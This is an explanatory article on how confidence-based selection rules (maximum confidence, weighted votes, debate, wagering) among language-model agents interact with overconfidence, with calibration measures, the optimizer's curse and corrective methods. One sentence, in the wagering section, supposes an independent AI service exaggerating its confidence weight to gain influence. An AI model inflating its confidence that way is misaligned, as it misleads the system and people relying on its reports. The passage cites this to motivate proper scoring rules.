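# Do AI Systems That Choose Among Agents' Answers Favour Overconfident Ones? Confidence Voting, Debate, Markets and Aggregation

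## What is overconfidence, and how do AI systems choose among several answers?

AI systems often put a question to several language models, or to one model repeatedly, and then choose or combine the answers. Each model instance that produces its own answer is an agent, and the procedure that turns the answers into one output is a selection rule. Many selection rules use the agents' confidence, a number or phrase expressing how likely an answer is to be right. An agent is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the rate at which its answers are right. Rules that use confidence might favour overconfident agents, since those agents look surest.

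Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, provides a case. Lee gave language models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, which from a 28-year-old and which from a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old had written the most formal of the three. Five of the models were current in mid-2026, and they did as follows, where a guesser would be right a third of the time:

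| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |

Suppose a system puts the question to all five models and outputs the most confident one's answer. Going by these averages, it would choose DeepSeek V4, which did worse than guessing, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would almost never choose Claude Fable 5, which was nearly always right. Lee did not build such a system, and chose the texts because they run against stereotype, so the case doesn't show how often this happens, only that it does happen with current models.

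### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence can mean three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them using the example of a student who has taken a ten-question quiz. She overestimates her performance if she believes she got five questions right but got only three. She overplaces herself if she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. The third error, overprecision, is being too sure of a belief, whatever the belief is about. When psychologists ask people many questions such as the length of the Nile, and ask for a range they are 90% certain contains each answer, the ranges are so narrow that they contain the true figure less than half the time.

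These errors can point in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but rank themselves above others. Moore and Healy explain that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so both estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their estimates of others. Overprecision does not reverse in this way. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but none that Moore and Healy review turns it into underprecision.

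Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters for selection rules, because these rules use the confidence attached to a single answer. For a single answer, overprecision is the same as overestimation, because being too sure that an answer is right means overestimating one's chance of being right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Overplacement need not be involved, since a rule can select an agent's answer for its confidence even if the agent has no opinion of the other agents.

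How overconfident models are depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, the models stated 34% confidence, but the real probability was about 10%. When it had to fall within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92%. Confidence changed less than the real probability did, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

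In Lee's test, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about one percentage point for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a gap of a tenth of a point for the same model at spotting such portraits, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by more than 20 points. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on a question-answering test and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. A ranking of agents by overconfidence on one kind of question may not hold on another.

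### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated agent gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. An agent can have either without the other. Take two imaginary agents that answer the same ten questions and go wrong on the same three:

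| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Agent A's confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B's confidence | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three errors. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 92%, yet discarding its answers below 90% would remove every error. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Agent A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Agent B scores 1.

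Two other measures recur in this literature. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Agent A gets (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21 and Agent B gets 0.219, so their scores are nearly the same even though their failings are opposite. An agent that guesses among four options and says 25% each time can expect 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran fifteen models on 200 four-option questions. The best scored 0.103, the worst scored 0.367, and five did worse than the guesser.

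Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between mean confidence $\bar p_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b-\bar y_b\rvert$$

Agent A's error is zero. With bins ten points wide, Agent B's error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. With bins twenty points wide, all ten of its answers fall into one bin and the error drops to 0.22, so it is worth checking the binning before comparing two studies.

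The Brier score has a further property that ECE lacks. It is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. An agent that believes its answer has probability $q$ of being right, and reports $p$, expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. If it believes 70% and says 90%, it expects 0.25 instead of 0.21. Under ECE an agent can do what Agent A does, announce its average success rate every time, and get a perfect score while keeping to itself whatever it knows about the particular question.

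Real models can resemble Agent B. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its mean stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Some of this overconfidence may come from how the conjectures were selected, since a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will tend to keep those it has overrated (an instance of the optimizer's curse). Higher ratings still tended to go to the conjectures it settled (AUROC 0.714). It settled 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

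A system with an AUROC of that size can avoid most of its errors by withholding doubtful answers, but it loses many valid answers too. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a system with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### The selection rules

The maximum-confidence rule outputs the answer given with the highest confidence. It does not use anything else the agents produced, so it outputs that answer even if four other agents agreed on a different one.

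Majority vote outputs the most frequent answer and ignores confidence. Over repeated samples of one model it goes by the name of self-consistency.

A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidences behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) applies this method to many reasoning traces from one model and adds a filter that keeps only the most confident traces. A variant described in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) first adjusts the weights because language models are generally overconfident.

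These three rules lie on one scale. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard, 2026) ranks $N$ samples by confidence and gives the sample at rank $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is zero, every sample counts the same and the result is a majority vote. As $\alpha$ grows, the top sample eventually outweighs all the others combined, which gives the maximum-confidence rule.

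Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly attributed the 17-year-old's text correctly, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 mostly attributed it to the 28-year-old. With those four split this way, a majority vote among the five models would depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right in 20 of 40 trials. When GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer, as it sometimes did, a plain vote would tie at two each, and weighting the votes by the models' average confidence would favour the wrong answer by 1.61 to 1.54.

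In multi-agent debate, the agents first answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the standard protocol, as described in *Debate or Vote* (2025), a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Agents can express confidence through how firmly they write, without giving a number.

When a judge chooses, a separate model reads the answers or the whole debate and picks an answer. *Roundtable Policy* (2025) compares methods including debate with a judge and a version of debate in which confidence signals guide the resolution.

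In an auction, the agents bid for the task and the system uses the highest bidder's answer. In a betting market, each agent stakes money or points on its prediction. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) treats the size of the stake as a confidence signal that other software can read directly. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use the stakes as weights for combining the predictions and pay the agents by a proper scoring rule once the truth is known. They do this partly because an independent AI service could exaggerate an ordinary confidence weight to gain influence.

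### Two ways to lose

Selecting by confidence can produce a worse answer than another rule would have produced from the same agents, as in Lee's case, where the most confident model was the least accurate. It can also leave the answer as good as before but report it with too much confidence. For example, if a system applies the maximum-confidence rule to Agents A and B from the table, it chooses Agent B's answer all ten times, because even Agent B's wrong answers carry 85% confidence, against Agent A's 70%. Accuracy stays at seven in ten, since the two agents err on the same questions, but average confidence rises from 70% to 92%, which a test of accuracy alone would not detect.

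The second loss can occur even when no agent states a confidence, because the rule for choosing an answer can supply one. Olvera and colleagues tested such rules on four models that answer questions about sound recordings. As the confidence in the chosen answer, the maximum-confidence rule uses the winning sample's score, majority vote uses the winner's share of the votes, and a rank-weighted vote uses the winner's share of the total weight. When at least three quarters of sixteen samples agreed, the majority answer was right only about 67% of the time. The maximum-confidence rule was consistently less accurate than the weighted votes. Going from three samples to sixteen raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the maximum-confidence rule, 2.8 under majority vote and 3.5 under the rank-weighted vote.

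### Where the confidence number comes from

A system can measure a language model's confidence in three ways. It can ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". It can use token probabilities. A model writes in small units of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the system can take the probability of the answer itself or average over the whole response. It can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, so eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 80%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into these groups, with ten based on token probabilities, thirteen on agreement and four on the model's stated confidence.

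Providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, and measuring agreement between sampled answers requires a model run for every sample. Stated confidence takes little computation and is available from any model, so it is easy to use in a system that mixes models from several companies. It is also unreliable, at least in small models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models, none above 7 billion parameters, for their confidence in three formats, and the rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In one format, the models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In another, they could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one. Under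 that rule, answering has a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the sources on 842 questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), because it stayed close to the average success rate, much as Agent A's does. Agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones and had the better Brier score. It is unsettled which source is better in other settings. Training on human feedback can damage the calibration of token probabilities, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated scores can then be better calibrated than token probabilities, though prompting alone does not reliably remove their overconfidence.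 *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which source does better can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are the same.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. They tested each of the four options both in the model's own turn of the conversation and in the user's, using six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, on average by 18 points when the model gave a percentage, 27 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when the researchers used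 the model's probability for the token "true". The proprietary model GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 8 to 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The experimenters had planted the answers, most of which the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from whose answer it is said to be, not from any reasoning behind it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, which is still large.

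If every agent inflated its confidence in its own answers equally, a maximum-confidence rule would still choose the same answers, and only the reported confidence would be less accurate. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 inflated its stated confidence by 1.5 percentage points, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 inflated its by 35. In a system that used both models and let each rate its own answers, a difference that large could determine which answer the system chose.

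## Why can choosing the most confident answer inflate confidence?

A maximum-confidence rule favours an agent that habitually inflates its confidence, but it can also inflate the reported confidence when no agent is biased. Every confidence estimate contains some error, so it will be too high for some answers and too low for others. An answer is more likely to have the highest confidence when its estimate is too high. The highest estimate therefore tends to be an overestimate, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

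### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate it with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so no single estimate is too high on average. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution. If $F(v)$ is the chance that one draw falls below $v$, and $f$ is the corresponding density, all three fall below $v$ with probability $F(v)^3$, and the largest averages

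$$\int v\cdot 3F(v)^2f(v)\,dv=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.85$$

The chosen option is still worth zero, so the analyst should expect it to fall 0.85 short of its estimate. The expected shortfall grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate, from 0.56 for two options to 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Neither normal errors nor equal options are essential, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) makes clear. Write $V$ for an estimate and $\mu$ for a true value, and let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is really best. Then

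$$V_c-\mu_c\;\ge\;V_c-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of $b$. If the estimates are unbiased, this error averages zero, so the error in the estimate of the chosen option averages zero or more.

When a system chooses among agents' answers, each answer is an option, its true value is its chance of being right, and the agent's confidence is the estimate of that value.

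In auctions, the same effect is called the winner's curse. If several contractors estimate the cost of a job, the one that bids lowest has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the contract. A reader raised this example in a comment on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who agreed that the mathematics is similar. Gelman also stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate is not itself a mistake. That option may well be the best bet, but its estimate is too optimistic.

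In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study firms that test several treatments and adopt the best performer. They distinguish the gap between the winner's estimated and true values from regret, the gap between the true values of the best treatment and the adopted one. In their simulations, choosing the winner by the uncorrected estimates kept regret lowest, but no single method was best for estimating the winner's value. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another helped when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed a lot.

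The curse weakens as the options move apart, because the best one then usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation one. A mistake in the simulation made the shortfalls in the 2006 paper too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

| Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Shortfall as first published | Corrected shortfall |
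|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

According to the corrected figures, an analyst who picks the best option nearly three times out of four still overestimates the chosen option by more than half a standard deviation.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the chosen estimate is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so selection adds no bias. Agents that run on the same model probably share many of their errors. Selection would then add less bias, but the shared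 errors would remain.

### Shrinking the estimates

To see how much the curse matters in general, suppose that the true values of $K$ options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $t^2$, and that the errors are independent with variance $s^2$. The estimates then have variance $t^2+s^2$. If $k$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (0.85 when $K$ is three), the highest estimate averages $m+k\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. Only part of the excess over $m$ is real. Among options with estimate $V$, the average true value is

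$$E[\mu\mid V]=m+\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(V-m)$$

The remaining fraction of the excess, $s^2/(t^2+s^2)$, is error. The selected estimate therefore overstates the option's true value by

$$\frac{s^2}{t^2+s^2}\cdot k\sqrt{t^2+s^2}=\frac{s^2k}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

When $t$ is zero and $s$ is one, this gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same expression for systems that measure several candidates and keep the best in each training round.

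As an illustration, take five answers whose chances of being right average 70% and vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors in the agents' confidence also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest confidence averages 78%, but the answer behind it is right 74% of the time. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points instead, the highest confidence averages 83% and the answer behind it is right 73% of the time. Noisier confidence makes the chosen answer look better and be slightly worse. (These figures are approximate, since a normal distribution has no upper limit and confidence stops at 100%.)

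Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with the average true value given that estimate, using the formula for $E[\mu\mid V]$. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. In the example with 5-point errors, shrinkage turns 78% into 74%, which is the rate at which such answers are right. Choosing the highest of the five estimates doesn't bring the bias back, because the shrunken figure is already correct on average for all the answers with that estimate. As long as the answers are independent, the other estimates contain no further information about this one.

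If all the agents are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so the system chooses the same answer but reports less confidence in it. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change. Suppose an agent with 10-point errors reports 85% confidence and an agent with 5-point errors reports 78%. Shrinkage lowers the first figure to 73% and the second to 74%, so the system chooses the second agent's answer instead.

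Smith and Winkler's original estimates are unbiased because the errors for any given option average out. But they are not calibrated, since only 74% of the answers with an estimate of 78% are right. The shrunken estimates are calibrated. Using calibrated agents avoids the optimizer's curse only if their answers are independent of one another, and answers to the same question usually are not.

Shrinkage also needs a prior, a view of the likely true values before any estimates come in, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where to get one. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, studies agents that reason correctly but start from different priors. An agent that tries to choose the action most likely to succeed is more likely to choose one whose chances it has overestimated than one it has underestimated. Suppose three actions each succeed half the time, and agents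 with no wish to be optimistic each rate one action at 60%, one at 50% and one at 40%, with different agents favouring different actions. Each agent chooses the action it rates highest, so it expects to succeed 60% of the time but succeeds only 50% of the time.

Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads agents to overestimate the precision of their estimates. His later paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, adds a related cause. Agents give more weight to information they think is precise, so they rely too heavily on information whose precision they have overestimated. This makes them overprecise overall, and more so as they get more data. Something similar may happen when a language model settles on one answer among several candidates. If so, a maximum-confidence rule chooses among answers whose confidence the model's own selection has already inflated.

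### Do people allow for the curse?

Someone who understood the curse could pick the best-looking option but expect less of it. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, ran four studies with students and managers to see whether people do this. In one, described in the Tuck School of Business's *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants saw the listing sheets of six recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people assigned a single house at random. In a further experiment, people overestimated the house they later chose even before choosing it, so they were not just justifying a decision.

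Other experiments asked participants to estimate the scores of job candidates or the amount of money in jars. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but overestimated the most valuable option in a set. The overestimation was worse when the true values were close together, when people were more uncertain about them, and when there were more options. These conditions correspond to a small $t$, a large $s$ and a large $k$ in the formula $s^2k/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, so people's errors grew under the same conditions as they would if nobody made any adjustment.

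Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, extend this to people who choose a product to launch, forecast its demand and decide how much to make. Forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products people launched. Under some conditions, people would have earned more by launching a product at random, because they based production on the inflated forecast. Presenting equivalent information in a more complicated form made forecasts noisier and people more overconfident about the products they chose.

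Choosing can also create overconfidence by distorting how people read evidence, which calls for a different remedy. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs a series of facts about a business venture, each written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs interpreted the facts as support for whichever decision they were already leaning towards, and grew more confident in it. The optimizer's curse doesn't require this distortion, so it would affect even a system that only compared numbers.

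### When one agent is always too sure

The curse is different when an agent's error is the same every time. Take five agents that are each right 70% of the time. Four are calibrated and always say 70%, while the fifth always says 95%. The maximum-confidence rule outputs the fifth agent's answer to every question, so it reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Adding more agents like the first four would not help, because the rule would still choose the fifth agent's answer.

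As with Agents A and B, the reported confidence gets worse but the accuracy doesn't. If the four calibrated agents are instead right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence, the rule still picks the fifth agent every time, and its accuracy is ten percentage points lower than if it had picked any of the others.

Real agents' confidence varies from question to question, but the variation may have little to do with which answers are right. Lee found that, within five of the six models in the author-age test, confidence either did not indicate which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong ones. A rule that picked the most confident answer from such models would mostly choose the model with the highest average confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise found that models overrated their own answers, both right and wrong.

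A constant bias is easy to find if someone grades the agents' past answers. Grading 100 answers from the fifth agent, which says 95%, would typically give an estimated accuracy of 70%, give or take nine points. The system could then treat that agent's "95%" as 70%, so the agent would tie with the others in the first version of the example and lose to them in the second. Shrinking every agent's confidence by the same formula would not do this, because the fifth agent's confidence would still be the highest.

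### When every agent is calibrated

Even that correction is not enough when all the agents answer the same question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and any agent is right 90% of the time on easy ones and 50% of the time on hard ones. An agent can't directly tell which kind it has, but gets a cue that is right 80% of the time. When the cue indicates an easy question, the agent's chance of being right is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. When it indicates a hard one, the chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The agent reports that chance as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated.

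Now let five such agents answer each question, with independent cues, and output the answer with the highest confidence, breaking ties at random. The highest report is 82% unless all five cues indicate a hard question. On easy questions that almost never happens (0.2⁵, or 0.03%). On hard questions it happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so on the other 67% at least one agent mistakes the question for an easy one and wins. Of the questions with a top report of 82%, 60% are easy and 40% hard, which makes the chosen answer right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the time. The gap grows with the number of agents:

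| Agents | Share of questions with a top report of 82% | Accuracy on those questions | Average reported confidence | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 66% | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | 95% | 71% | 81% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% | 82% | 70% |

Each extra agent makes it more likely that at least one of them will misread a hard question. Accuracy stays at 70% because the cue in this example is about the question and doesn't help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

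The maximum-confidence rule ignores the other agents' reports, which also bear on how hard the question is. It assigns 82% confidence to the chosen answer whether one agent reports 82% and the other four report 58%, or all five report 82%. In the first case, the question is almost certainly hard, and the chosen answer is right only 51% of the time. In the second, the question is almost certainly easy, and the chosen answer is right 90% of the time.

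In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language models. One model generated candidate answers, and another, called the verifier, scored how likely each was to be right. With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, 92% of the individual answers that scored between 80% and 90% were right, so the verifier was somewhat underconfident. When the system kept only the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, 78% of the answers in the same range were right. They then calibrated verifiers on individual answers and tested them on the highest-scoring of 16 candidates. The selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of generator and verifier. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened with the number of candidates in all 126 runs where they varied it.

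Zhuang and colleagues also prove that adding candidates cannot make a winning answer with a given score more likely to be right, under two assumptions. Scores must tend to be higher on easier questions, and an answer with a given score must be at least as likely to be right on an easier question as on a harder one. An answer that scores 85%, for example, wins only if every other candidate scores lower, which happens more often on hard questions. Adding candidates therefore increases the share of hard questions among the wins at that score.

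The data from Zhuang and colleagues fit the second assumption but don't prove it. They used the average score of the competing candidates to judge how easy each question was. Among answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 80% and 90%, 75.6% were right on the hardest group of questions, 93.4% on the middle group and 98.3% on the easiest, differences that can't be seen from the winning score alone.

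### When selection does no harm

The problem in the five-agent example arises because the question is equally hard for every agent. Suppose instead that the question has two equally likely answers and that each agent has its own independent evidence. An agent's evidence is good half the time, and the agent is then right in 90% of cases. Otherwise the evidence is useless, and the agent is right in 50% of cases. Each agent also gets a cue to the quality of its own evidence. The cue is right 80% of the time, so the agent again reports 82% or 58% confidence.

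The highest report is now 82% on 31 questions out of 32, and answers with that report are right 82% of the time. Each agent's report depends only on its own evidence, so the other agents' reports do not change the chance that this agent is right. Over all questions, average reported confidence and accuracy are both 81%. Choosing the most confident answer also raises accuracy by 11 points over a single agent, because it selects agents with good evidence. Confidence matches accuracy only on average, since the chosen answer is more likely to be right when the other agents agree with it than when they don't. Methods that combine agents' confidences address this difference.

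Zhuang and colleagues also show that selection leaves confidence calibrated if it is calibrated given everything that determines which answer the system outputs. This condition holds in the private-evidence example, because an agent that reports 82% confidence is right 82% of the time whatever the other agents report. It fails in the shared-difficulty example, because an agent that reports 82% may be right 51% or 90% of the time, depending on the other reports.

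Choosing the most confident answer therefore inflates the reported confidence when the system doesn't adjust the winner's confidence for the selection and at least one of three things is true: the confidences are noisy and nobody has shrunk them to correct for it, some agents are more biased than others, or the agents are individually calibrated but share a difficulty that their separate reports only partly reflect. Adding candidates increases the inflation when the cause is noise or shared difficulty, but a single biased agent is enough when the cause is bias.

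### Adjusting for selection

The most direct adjustment is to calibrate the system's confidence against how often its selected answers are right. Zhuang and colleagues did this with a statistical model that uses the winning score, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates. For systems that keep the best of several answers, conventional calibration left between 0.8 and 14.6 percentage points of overconfidence. With the new method, the gap ranged from 1.2 points of underconfidence to 0.3 points of overconfidence. But when they applied the method to datasets unlike those they had fitted it on, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained across the systems they tested.

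The same precaution applies to a system that accepts answers only above some level of confidence. Zhuang and colleagues used individual answers to set thresholds that should have kept errors to 5% of accepted answers. When the system selected the best of 16 answers, errors exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations of models. Thresholds set on the selected answers met the target in all 67. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, found a similar effect with seven open-weight models of at most 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The method often found no threshold that it could guarantee would meet the target. When the system kept the best of 32 answers, the method found a threshold in four cases, and in three of them the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target.

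Another remedy is to get a second opinion on the chosen answer alone. In *From Noise to Bias*, getting a second independent forecast for the chosen product substantially reduced the overconfidence. The second forecaster's errors did not affect the choice, so that forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. An AI system could have a new agent rate the winning answer.

This works only if the second opinion does not share the first one's bias. Analysts often use one statistical model to choose a policy and a second, trained on separate data, to estimate its benefit. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that this estimate can be far too high even when the models are accurate and calibrated on ordinary data, because both can be wrong in the same direction about the cases that the policy favours. They also simulated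 the placement of refugees in cities under conditions where no policy could do better than random placement. Standard model-based methods still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. Two agents that run on the same language model, or on models with similar training, may share biases in the same way.

Selection can also make records of past results misleading. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, considers investors who judge a new project by how past projects with similar signals turned out. They see results only for projects that somebody carried out, and most of these also looked good to the investors who backed them. Because the investors ignore this selection, they become overoptimistic and invest too much. A system that grades only the answers it outputs will have a similar gap in its records, because it grades an agent's answer only when that agent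 was the most confident.

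## When is the most confident answer also the best one?

Adjusting for selection corrects the confidence a system reports, but it doesn't make the chosen answer right. The most confident answer is the best choice only if it is right more often than the answers it beats. Psychologists have studied when this holds for pairs of people, and researchers have more recently tested it on repeated samples from one language model.

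### Pairs of people

Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained an odd target. Each person first decided alone. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member when the two were about equally good at the task and could talk freely. When one was much worse than the other, the pair did no better than its better member and could even do worse. Bahrami and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that people can tell how likely they are to be right on a given trial and can communicate this to a partner.

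A simple model, close to the one they used, shows why similar ability matters. Suppose each person sees the true signal plus a random error, and is more confident the larger this impression is compared with their own usual error. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strength of the signal divided by each person's usual error. If the errors are independent and normal, the first person alone is right with probability $\Phi(s_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more confident of the two is right with probability

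$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Choosing the more confident answer beats relying on the better person only if the weaker person's $s$ is more than 0.41 times the better person's. Suppose one person is right 84% of the time. If their partner is equally able, the more confident answer is right 92% of the time. If the partner is right 66% of the time, it is right 84% of the time, so the pair gains nothing. If the partner is right 58% of the time, it is right only 80% of the time. The weaker partner is less confident on average, but not by enough, so the pair follows that partner too often.

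In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested whether the pairs needed to talk. In the first study, 38 students did the odd-target task alone. On each of 256 trials, they gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy, who had never worked together, and applied the maximum-confidence rule to each pair.

Before doing so, Koriat rescaled every student's confidence. If student $i$ has mean confidence $m_i$ and standard deviation $d_i$, and $m$ and $d$ are the values for the whole group, a confidence $c$ becomes

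$$c' = m+\frac{d}{d_i}\,(c-m_i)$$

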